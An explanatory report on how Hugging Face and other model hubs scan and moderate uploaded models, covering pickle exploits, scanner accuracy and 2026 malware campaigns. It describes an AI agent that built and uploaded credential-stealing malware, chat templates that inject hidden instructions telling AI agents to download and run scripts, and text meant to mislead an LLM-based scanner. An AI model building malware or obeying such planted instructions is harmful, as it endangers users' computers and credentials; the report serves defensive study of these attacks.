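# How model hubs scan and moderate uploads of modified AI models

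## What is a model hub, and what do people upload to it?

A model hub is a website where people publish AI models for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face, which three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016, according to DW. Anyone with an account can publish there. Some uploads come from the companies that trained the models, such as Google, IBM or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Many others come from people who changed or copied one of those models and published the result under their own name. These derivative models are hard to moderate because the hub has to judge a change that a stranger made somewhere in several gigabytes of numbers.

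### What a repository holds

Every model on Hugging Face is stored in its own repository, a folder that Hugging Face says "can contain all your files". Git, a version control system that programmers use for source code, records each change to the folder.

Most of the folder's size comes from the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds. A small language model commonly has seven billion weights, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. A configuration file describes the model's architecture (how many layers it has and how wide they are) so that software can put the weights in the right places. Some repositories also include Python code, usually because the standard software libraries don't support the model's design.

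Models built for conversation also come with a chat template. This small script turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives, and the software runs it before every reply, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Someone who edits the template can therefore change that text without changing the model's weights.

The uploader also writes a model card, a text file named README.md that the site displays as the model's public page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how it was trained and on which datasets, and its evaluation results. In a block of metadata at the top, the uploader lists the license, the languages and the name of the base model, from which this one derives.

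Weights also need a file format, and three are relevant here: pickle, safetensors and GGUF. Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, and a pickle file can run code when someone opens it. In *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face repeats the standard advice not to open pickle data from untrusted sources, but acknowledges that the format "isn't going anywhere soon". Safetensors holds only arrays of numbers and a short header that describes them, and Düzgün notes that the loading software rejects a file if the arrays declared in the header do not fill it exactly. GGUF is the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. A GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata and the weights, and the metadata includes the chat template. With pickle and safetensors, the template is normally a separate file in the repository.

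### From commit to public download

To publish a model, a person needs a Hugging Face account and an access token, a string that works like a password for software. Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* sets out the remaining steps. The publisher opens a form, picks an owner and a name for the repository, and marks it public or private. The license field is optional, and so is the model card that the site prompts for. The publisher can upload files through the browser, with a one-line command, or through Git. With Git, the publisher bundles the files into a commit, a saved set of changes with a short message, and pushes it to the site, which the guide presents as the last step.

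If the repository is public, other people can now download the model. No Hugging Face employee approves it at any point.

A commit starts an automatic scan but does not wait for it to finish. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the delay can be up to a few minutes, during which the file is listed without an "ok" or "infected" badge. A missing badge can also mean that the scan failed with an error, so visitors cannot tell whether a file is still in the queue or could not be scanned. When a scan finds something unsafe, the site warns visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

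A model's owner can push a new commit at any time after the first upload, so people who download the model next week may get different files from those who downloaded it today. The security company Protect AI scans models for Hugging Face. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025, or about three versions per repository. A hub that checked each repository only once, when it first appeared, would have missed roughly two-thirds of those versions.

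### Kinds of derivative

People make derivatives in half a dozen ways, and the differences matter for what a check could find.

| Kind | What its maker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data, which shifts its weights | A general chat model with extra training on medical questions |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original weights alone | A small file that gives an image model one illustrator's style |
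| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic | InfinityRP-v1-7B combined with a version of Layla, the case in Hugging Face's documentation |
| Quantized or converted copy | Stores the weights at lower precision, or rewrites them in another format | A GGUF copy of a Llama model, small enough for a laptop |
| Abliterated model | Edits the weights to remove most of the model's tendency to refuse requests | A copy of Google's Gemma that answers questions the original turns down |
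| Re-upload | Publishes an existing model again from another account | A mirror of a model that its publisher has deleted |

An adapter does nothing without the model it was made for, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page for beginners, advises publishers to state the exact base model, its revision and its chat template. It also recommends releasing the adapter by default, rather than a full copy of the model with the adapter merged in. A separate adapter is also easier to inspect, because the change is in its own file. Merging it spreads the change through a weights file that otherwise looks like the original.

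These categories overlap. For example, abliterated models, which some people want hubs to remove, often reach users as quantized GGUF copies made by someone other than the person who abliterated them.

Hugging Face's own scheme is coarser than the table. Its metadata has only four labels for a model's relation to its base model: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized. None covers abliteration or a plain re-upload, so the uploader has to pick the closest label or leave the field empty. The site can infer the relation, but the uploader supplies the base model's name. Hugging Face also suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository linked to the original, which adds repositories even when nobody has trained anything new.

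### How many there are

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a crawl of the whole site on 28 February 2026 found 2,669,509 public model repositories. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 on 26 November, a net gain of about 604,000 in nine months, or about 2,200 a day.

The number of new uploads must be higher than that net figure, which subtracts repositories that disappeared in the meantime, but it is hard to say by how much. Nearly 734,000 of the repositories in the February crawl were less than six months old, or about 4,000 new ones a day. The difference may mean that publishing slowed during 2026 or that many repositories disappear within months of being uploaded. Two counts, made by different people with different crawlers, are not enough to tell.

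Most of these repositories attract very little attention. Wu and colleagues excluded the newest ones and those smaller than 300 mebibytes, since small repositories often hold no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909, about 7 percent, had at least two likes. Downloads are also concentrated in a small number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which used Hugging Face's complete download records for June 2020 to August 2025, found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. This concentration makes popularity an obvious way to choose which models to audit.

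### Family trees

People also modify models that are themselves modified versions of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest map of these relationships. It uses metadata from 1.86 million Hugging Face models to link them to their declared parent models.

One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree contained IBM's base model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these came directly from the base model, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants, which made up the other 128 derivatives and extended the tree to five generations. If somebody had slipped an unwanted behavior into either of those two fine-tunes, it could have passed to dozens of models whose makers knew nothing about it.

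Laufer and colleagues found that as models are modified over successive generations, their licenses tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms toward permissive ones, sometimes departing from the parent model's terms. For instance, models under Meta's Llama 3 license generally come earlier in the line than models under Apache 2.0, a license with few conditions. Model cards also get shorter over the generations and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Only 67 percent of the 1.86 million models had a card. The median card was about 238 words long, and the shortest was 11 characters. So a person who downloads a distant descendant usually has less information about it than a person who downloads the original, although more people have modified the weights.

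Laufer and colleagues also found that the metadata and model cards of two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's. They did not compare weights, so this finding describes how people label their uploads, not how the models behave.

The family trees also depend on what uploaders choose to declare. Hugging Face's metadata often lacks derivations and other details, so Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record them for the most downloaded models. An uploader who leaves the base-model field blank starts what looks like a new family, even if the weights came from another model, so the true trees are presumably larger than the recorded ones.

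### Who downloads derivatives

Download records show that these copies are now mainstream. Longpre and colleagues (four of the nine work at Hugging Face) counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, with 16.4 percent of downloads. This account publishes quantized copies of other developers' models for use in LM Studio. DeepSeek, which became famous that year for its R1 model, had 9.6 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6 percent.

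Two more of the top ten accounts do similar work. Comfy, with 5.4 percent, repackages image and video models for a popular image-making program, and mlx-community, with 2.6 percent, converts models to run on Apple computers. Together, the three accounts took about 24 percent. This is a lower bound on the share that goes to derivatives, because it leaves out nearly every fine-tune and adapter on the site, as well as all the smaller repackagers. The bound is rough because it counts everything from the three accounts as derivative, which is not quite true.

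Longpre and colleagues describe these publishers as a new layer of intermediaries between the makers of base models and the people who use them. Users therefore have to trust a second party. For example, someone who runs a quantized copy of DeepSeek's model relies on DeepSeek for the training and on the copy's publisher to have made no changes other than quantization.

### Who runs the largest hub

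Hugging Face is still an independent company, but it has agreed to be bought by the chipmaker Nvidia for $12,930,300,000, in a deal Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote that the site had more than 18 million users. Huang promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips. Huang also wrote that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but did not say how.

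Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. Fortune (2026) reported from a securities filing that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this was still the target on 4 December 2026, with regulatory clearance outstanding. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models there. If the sale goes through, one of the site's biggest uploaders will own the company that decides which uploads stay up.

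### What a hub may have to judge

Any hub may have to decide whether a file is safe to open, whether the hub's rules allow the model, and whether the model behaves as its card describes. People often use the word "safe" for all three, but an upload can easily pass one check and fail another. A pickle file that installs a virus may contain a good translation model. An abliterated model in safetensors format can be harmless to open and honestly labeled, yet people may still demand its removal because of what it will write.

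Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, treats these two problems separately. Its public guide, *Hugging Face*, warns about unsafe code in model files and points to Protect AI's scans for it. The guide also warns about models that can generate non-consensual or other harmful material. Hugging Face says it removes such models when they breach its policies.

Neither warning covers a model that opens safely, breaks no visible rule and does something its model card doesn't mention. For example, someone could fine-tune a model on medical questions and also train it to give the wrong dose for one drug. The file would be ordinary, the card would be plausible, and a malware scan would find nothing.

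## What do the automatic file scans check, and how accurate are they?

Hugging Face checks uploads with six scanners. ClamAV looks for malware, picklescan for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and TruffleHog for passwords and keys left in files by mistake. The security companies Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal supply the other three. None of the six runs a model to see how it answers.

### Antivirus and leaked keys

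ClamAV, a free antivirus program from Cisco, scans every file in a repository at each commit. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024), it looks for the signatures of known malware. A signature is a pattern of bytes that identifies a particular malicious program. The "ok" or "infected" badge beside the file shows the result.

Signatures work against viruses already in circulation, but the malicious part of a pickle file can be a line or two of code that nobody has seen before. Cisco has updated ClamAV to detect risky code in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl, and says the check takes milliseconds. Hugging Face's pickle page, which still says ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits, is out of date. Cisco also agreed to scan every public file on Hugging Face. Its announcement gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the update helps.

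TruffleHog searches for access keys, such as one that a programmer forgot to remove from a Python file. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that TruffleHog runs on every push and checks whether each key still works with the service that issued it. If the key works, Hugging Face emails the person who pushed it but shows visitors nothing. It sends no email about keys that TruffleHog could not confirm, which can include working keys if a network error disrupted the check. Users can also turn the emails off.

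Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports that 6,003 public datasets on the site contain 221,303 working credentials. Ayrey's company makes TruffleHog and so benefits from a high count, which also covers only datasets, not models. Still, the count suggests that many owners either got no email or didn't act on it.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Most of the instructions just supply data, such as a number or a piece of text, but GLOBAL imports a function or data type from a library on the user's computer, and REDUCE calls it.

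Harmless models need these instructions too. PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train models, usually keeps a model's weights in an OrderedDict, a standard Python type that stores named entries in a fixed order. When someone opens the file, Python first has to create an empty OrderedDict:

| Instruction | What Python does | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL "collections OrderedDict" | Imports the type OrderedDict from Python's collections library | OrderedDict |
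| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | OrderedDict, |
| REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls OrderedDict with no arguments and puts the result back | An empty dictionary |

Later instructions fill the dictionary with the model's layer names and weights. A final STOP instruction returns the finished object to the program that opened the file.

GLOBAL can import more than types like OrderedDict. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the file uses it to import exec, a built-in function that runs text as Python code, and REDUCE calls exec on a line that prints a joke message. A person who opens the file sees the message and then gets the expected data. With a different line, the same two instructions could delete files or install a virus, and the data would still load as usual.

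### How scanners judge an import

Hugging Face runs Picklescan on every uploaded pickle file. Picklescan reads the file's instructions without carrying them out, records everything the file would import, and compares those names with lists of safe and unsafe imports. The site shows the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

Hugging Face's *unsafe-model*, a test repository, shows what a visitor sees when picklescan flags a file. A line above the file list says the model has one file "scanned as unsafe". The import that caused the warning, `__builtin__.exec`, appears next to the file, with a link headed "How to fix it?". The 751-byte file is still in the list.

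A scanner can check a file's imports against a denylist of dangerous ones or an allowlist of harmless ones. A scanner with a denylist flags a file that imports exec and passes one that imports OrderedDict, but it also passes any file whose dangerous imports aren't on the list. A scanner with an allowlist flags every import that isn't on the list, which can include harmless functions from little-known libraries as well as exec.

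*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, argues for allowlists because nobody can list every dangerous function in every Python library, whereas most popular models import the same few harmless ones. The company built an allowlist for its scanner, Fickling, from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's top repositories. The list includes only imports that cannot run code, change an object's attributes, import something else or open another pickle. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99 percent of the clean ones.

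That test was fairly easy for Fickling. The clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the allowlist, and the company made the malicious files by adding harmful code to clean ones. The results show that an allowlist can work for ordinary models, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles unusual ones.

Some functions, such as getattr, are hard to put on either list. getattr fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO models, which find objects in images, often use it to fetch the function that processes an image, but an attacker can use it to fetch a function that runs commands on the computer. Both files contain the name getattr, so a scanner that looks only at names has to flag both or pass both.

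Hugging Face says that picklescan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. Researchers have repeatedly built malicious files that the scanners on Hugging Face fail to flag.

### The outside scanners

Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, reads the files in public repositories. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says Guardian catches exploits in pickle, in Keras (another model format that can contain code) and elsewhere. Guardian compares files with Protect AI's catalog of known exploits, which the company expands partly by paying outside researchers for the exploits they report. Visitors see an alert beside the file and can open a longer report on Protect AI's site.

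Protect AI treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. In April 2025, it claimed to have found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, a little under 4 percent of the repositories it had scanned. Because of this policy, the 51,700 models include harmless ones, so the number is not a count of malicious models.

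JFrog's scanner first looks for code that runs automatically, then decompiles it and analyzes what it does. Hugging Face says JFrog designed the scanner to reduce false positives, since code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine file types that the scanner reads, including pickle, PyTorch, NumPy and GGUF. Safetensors is not on the list, presumably because the format has no place for code. The scanner's verdict appears on the same page as the other scanners' results, but it can arrive well after the antivirus badge because the scanner runs every few hours.

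When JFrog (2025) announced the partnership, it claimed that more than 96 percent of the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" were false positives. It also counted more than 28,000 models labeled "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. It argued that so many warnings teach people to ignore them. JFrog used these numbers to promote a scanner, so they need independent support, and some has since appeared.

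Protect AI and JFrog disagree partly about what a false positive is. JFrog considers a warning about getattr in a harmless YOLO model a false positive. Under Protect AI's policy, the warning is correct if the file could run arbitrary code, even if it does nothing harmful. JFrog's definition is more useful for finding out whether a model is malicious, but a bank that wants no unexpected code on its computers might prefer Protect AI's.

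VirusTotal collects verdicts on files from many antivirus programs. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has looked up the files on a page in VirusTotal's database whenever someone visits the page (xcid and bquintero, 2025, *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*). It sends only each file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. If VirusTotal has analyzed a file with the same hash, the page shows the verdict. According to VirusTotal (2025), a file it considers unsafe also gets a link to the full public report.

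Changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so this lookup recognizes only exact copies of files that VirusTotal has already seen. It can catch a known virus that someone uploads again, but a new fine-tune has a new hash, so the lookup would return nothing. Hugging Face sometimes goes further than the announcement described. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had uploaded all the files from two public repositories to VirusTotal for scanning.

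### What an "unsafe" label does

An "unsafe" label does not block the download. The only consequences Hugging Face describes are the warning to visitors and the advice to the owner, and people do download files with the label. When researchers looked at popular repositories in 2026, one from the makers of the protein-design model BoltzGen contained an "unsafe" file and had about 600,000 downloads a month.

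Blocking is available as a paid product. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian's customers, and JFrog sells a proxy that stops a company's employees from downloading models it considers high-risk. These products protect only their customers, because the file stays on the hub.

The warnings are also easy to miss, because many people download models with a command or a script and never open the web page. One such user asked in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Is there any way to get model scan results*, how to see the results before downloading a malicious file. The reply described an option in Hugging Face's software that adds scan results to a list of files. The option is off by default because fetching the results is more work for the server.

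Owners who think a warning is wrong also have no obvious way to contest it. In *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, another forum thread, a user asked how to report a suspected mistake on a model from CIRCL, a computer security team in Luxembourg. The person who answered didn't know much about the procedure and gave the email address from the pickle page.

Private repositories get fewer scans than public ones. Hugging Face said in 2024 that its own pipeline of ClamAV, picklescan and TruffleHog covers "all repos and commits", which should include private ones. Guardian scans only public repositories, and Hugging Face announced the VirusTotal lookups for public repositories.

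It is less clear whether the scans cover gated repositories, whose files people can download only after accepting conditions or getting approval. The statement about all repositories should include them. They may also count as public for the outside scanners, since anyone can see that they exist, but Hugging Face's pages about those scanners do not mention gating. An outside company would need permission to read the files, and it is unclear whether it has that permission.

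### Why safetensors removes the risk

Safetensors avoids the pickle problem because its files contain no instructions. A program that opens a safetensors file just copies its arrays of numbers into memory. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL or REDUCE, so a file cannot make the program import or call anything, and a scanner has no imports to assess.

GGUF also stores data rather than instructions, but is less strict than safetensors. Düzgün points out that programs that load GGUF files ignore any extra bytes after the weights, and at least one malware campaign has hidden a program in those bytes.

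Safetensors protects only the weights file. A repository with safetensors weights can also contain a harmful Python script, which will run on the user's computer if the user allows it.

People who have to open a pickle file can use a restricted loader, which refuses every import outside an allowlist. PyTorch includes one. These loaders also reject some harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a research loader called PickleBall failed to open 51 of 252 benign models, or 20 percent. It failed on 36 of the 51 YOLO models in the test.

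### How common pickle still is

The accuracy of pickle scanners still matters because not everyone has moved to safetensors. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The publishers of these files included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular repository with pickle files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

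They also recorded what Hugging Face's pickle scan had said about each file:

| Hugging Face's result | Pickle files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% |

Almost a third of the files had a "caution" label. Users learn very little from a warning that common, which was JFrog's complaint about the "suspicious" label. The 685 files without a valid result are also a problem, because visitors would have had no pickle verdict for them. One came from an IBM repository with 2.6 million downloads a month.

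Qin and colleagues then read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and all 685 files without a result, and found nothing malicious. Most of the 21 were YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way. Every "unsafe" label in this sample was therefore a false alarm, which fits JFrog's claim that more than 96 percent are. But the sample came from popular repositories, where malware is least expected, and a larger share of the warnings may be right among obscure uploads.

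The survey shows that the warnings are often wrong, but it can't show how often Hugging Face labels a malicious file "safe", because it did not inspect the 5,840 files with that label.

When Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan themselves on the 706 harmless files, it wrongly flagged 177 (25.1 percent). Hugging Face had either called these files unsafe or failed to scan them, so they probably include more difficult cases than a random selection would, and the 25.1 percent error rate doesn't apply to the whole site.

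### How DITTO works

Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, that checks how a file uses an import as well as the import's name. DITTO uses the model's own library, such as PyTorch, to find the pickle instructions in the file, then takes over before Python can run them. This avoids a common failure of older scanners, which use their own search methods and sometimes miss the instructions.

It then works through the instructions itself, carrying out the routine ones but only recording what each risky import or call would have done and with which arguments. In one malicious file, the record had 258 steps. DITTO kept two of them, the import of a function that runs text as code and the call to that function.

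Finally, DITTO gives the shortened record to a language model, by default a version of DeepSeek V4, which classifies the file as either just rebuilding a model or doing something else. For a YOLO model, the record shows that getattr fetches the image-processing function and that nothing touches the disk or the network afterward.

Shortening the record cut the text that the language model had to read by 89 percent on average. Without this step, false alarms in the main test rose from 7 to 50.

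### The benchmark

For that test, Qin and colleagues assembled 1,051 pickle files, 959 harmless and 92 malicious, and ran DITTO and three older scanners on them. The older scanners were ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI that works mainly from a denylist; Fickling, which uses an allowlist; and PickleScan, the one Hugging Face uses, which uses both kinds of list.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 score | Seconds per file |
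|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that a scanner flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passes. The F1 score combines two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

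F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DITTO flagged all 92 malicious files and, on average, about 7 harmless ones. This gives it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.93 (92/99) and an F1 of about 0.96. PickleScan also caught every malicious file it scanned, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct, so its F1 was just 0.382.

The older scanners' results look better than they should because files that a scanner could not read don't count as misses. All three failed to read the same seven malicious files. PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0 percent excludes those seven, and ModelScan's 0.776 excludes the one-fifth of the benchmark that it failed to scan.

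Fickling's benchmark result is surprising because the tool passed 99 percent of clean files in Trail of Bits' own test. Qin and colleagues attribute the result to Fickling's default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in Python types. Trail of Bits tested a longer list that it had made for AI models. If the benchmark used the short list, as this explanation suggests, the two tests measured different settings, and neither shows how the longer list would perform on the benchmark.

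### What 92 malicious files can show

The 92 malicious files are a small, non-random sample for estimating how often a scanner misses something. Most come from earlier collections of known attacks, and Qin and colleagues built nine themselves. Even with a random sample of 92 malicious models, a scanner that caught every one could still have a true miss rate of about 3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. DITTO's code is also public, so an attacker can test a new file against it before uploading.

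The labels in such collections can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues dropped one model that earlier researchers had listed as malicious, after they ran it in isolation and found that it did nothing harmful.

The share of files that are malicious matters even more. In the benchmark it is about one in eleven, but on a real hub it is surely far lower. If it were one in a thousand and a hub scanned 10,000 pickle files, DITTO would catch the 10 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 70 others, so only one warning in eight would be right. Its F1 would fall from 0.966 to about 0.22 solely because of the different mix of files. PickleScan, at its benchmark rate, would wrongly flag nearly 2,900.

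A person can check 80 warnings but probably can't check almost 2,900. This is the best argument for DITTO, and it doesn't depend on the exact rates being right. The extra time is also manageable. At 4.2 seconds each, all 9,544 pickle files in the survey would take about 11 hours on the laptop that Qin and colleagues used, with the language model running on a remote service.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that print a message and do no damage. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. With the default model, it produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in 7 of them the output explained why the file was harmless and then labeled it malicious. A hub that adopted DITTO would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the language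 model.

An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. In preliminary tests, DITTO still detected the malicious file, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

The benchmark also leaves out most of the scanners whose results appear on Hugging Face. It includes PickleScan but not Guardian, JFrog's scanner or the updated ClamAV. Public evidence on the accuracy of those three still comes mainly from the companies that make them.

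## What have real malware campaigns on hubs looked like?

In most of the attacks that researchers found on Hugging Face in 2026, attackers used chat templates, scripts or configuration files, or hid a program in a part of a file that model software never reads. These attacks did not depend on pickle files.

The broadest evidence comes from Malspark, a project for which the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site on 26 November 2026. The scan looked for tampered chat templates and data hidden in GGUF files. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and these repositories had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. All five offered GGUF copies of "uncensored" models. People who want such a model usually have to get it from a stranger, because the companies that train models rarely publish versions without refusals.

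### The Mir2k campaign

Mir2k published two models: an abliterated version of Qwen3.5 9B, with 1,488 downloads, and Inkling-2 Mini Uncensored, with 458. Each file contained a Windows program of about 11 megabytes in the ignored space after the weights, so both models worked normally.

The chat templates were harmless until Mir2k changed them, days after the models became public. This timeline combines Düzgün's report with three news accounts: ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) and Faisal (2026), *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*.

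| Date (November 2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon, and uploads the first model |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads the second model |
| 26 | Mir2k replaces both chat templates, twice; Düzgün scans the site |
| 27 | Düzgün publishes the results, with all five repositories still online |
| 28 | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled them |
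| 29 | KIberblick checks Hugging Face's records and confirms that all five are disabled |

Hugging Face therefore acted on 27 or 28 November, five or six days after the first upload and within about two days of the template change.

The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to paste into PowerShell, the Windows command line, which would start the hidden program. In Mir2k's first version, the command looked for the model only in the Downloads folder, but in the second it searched the user's whole Windows profile, which holds their personal folders.

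The program, ollie, is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer from elsewhere. It also steals browser passwords, looks for cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer is idle.

The title of Düzgün's post mentions "2400+ victims", which is almost certainly too high because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün acknowledges. Loading the model did no damage unless the user also pasted the command. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template with instructions to start it. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

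### Templates aimed at AI agents

The three timdedid repositories contained the same file, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, under three names. They had 482 downloads in total. When a user's message included the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for the model to download and run a script.

An AI agent with command-line access can carry out that instruction, though an ordinary chatbot can't. The user would not see the instruction because the chat window doesn't show text that the template adds. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün couldn't recover what the script was meant to install, so the campaign's purpose is unclear.

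A chat template is a program, but most software for GGUF models runs it in a restricted environment where it can't open files or start other programs. These attacks work anyway because the template only has to add text to the conversation, which templates normally do. Safetensors models have chat templates too, so a user who picks that safer format is still exposed.

Researchers had already warned about attacks that use templates. According to Düzgün, the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues tested the attack in 2026 on 18 models and four programs that run them. Düzgün found no earlier public report of a campaign like Mir2k's, which combined a program stored in the model file with a template that changed days later.

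The hidden program is much easier to check for than the malicious template. A GGUF file's header shows where the weights end, so a hub can compare that position with the file's size and flag any large excess. Templates are harder to judge because many legitimate ones also add instructions to the conversation. The five that Düzgün found were blatant because they included a request for a PowerShell command, which a harmless template doesn't need. A template that subtly biased a model's advice would look much more like an ordinary one.

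### Why a scan at first upload is not enough

If Hugging Face had examined Mir2k's templates only when the models first appeared, it would have found nothing wrong with them. It would have had to examine them again on 26 November.

Repeating the existing scans would not have been enough, though. Hugging Face already scans every commit, and according to ThreatRoundup, its antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. It is unclear whether JFrog's scanner, which also reads GGUF files, had checked them. A hub needs to recheck a repository whenever it changes, using checks that cover the part that changed.

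Both files contained the hidden program from the start, so a check for extra data after the weights would have caught the first model on 22 November, four days before its template became dangerous.

Disabling a repository also does not remove copies elsewhere. KIberblick notes that people who had already downloaded one of the models still have the file. On 29 November it found a timdedid model on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where the page showed 173 downloads. The file's hash matched the one in Düzgün's report. If hubs shared the hashes of files they remove, Ollama could have found this copy by checking its files against them.

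### Malware published by an AI agent

Three days before Düzgün's report, JFrog described another campaign in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had uploaded a repository named llama-3.2-1b-tuned that day. The account presented it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama, but its files contained code for stealing credentials instead of a working model.

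JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the repository. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The code collected passwords and access keys from any computer that loaded the model, then saved them to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. It first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload. The agent so published its own OpenAI key, its database password and a list of its tasks, which showed that it was also running a phishing server.

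The first repository had three ways to run code on a user's computer:

- Python files, which run if the user allows code from the repository
- two malicious pickle files
- a chat template that tried to break out of its restricted environment

Current software blocks two of these routes by default. PyTorch has refused such pickle files since version 2.6, and transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, runs templates in a sandbox. Some servers that run models do not sandbox templates, so a malicious template could still have worked there. For most people with up-to-date software, the danger was allowing the Python files to run.

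The account next uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how the loading software would react. Five hours after the first upload, it published mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Its harmful code was in Python files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. A hub could flag any repository presented as a seven-billion-weight model that has no weights, but this would produce plenty of false alarms because many harmless repositories are empty or unfinished.

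Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. The two meant to hold stolen data were empty when JFrog checked, so the agent is the only known victim.

Other attackers have used Hugging Face only for storage. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator kept malware on the site and later put stolen data in private datasets there. Victims never had to download a model, and a hub that scanned only model repositories would miss the campaign.

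### Flaws in the software that loads models

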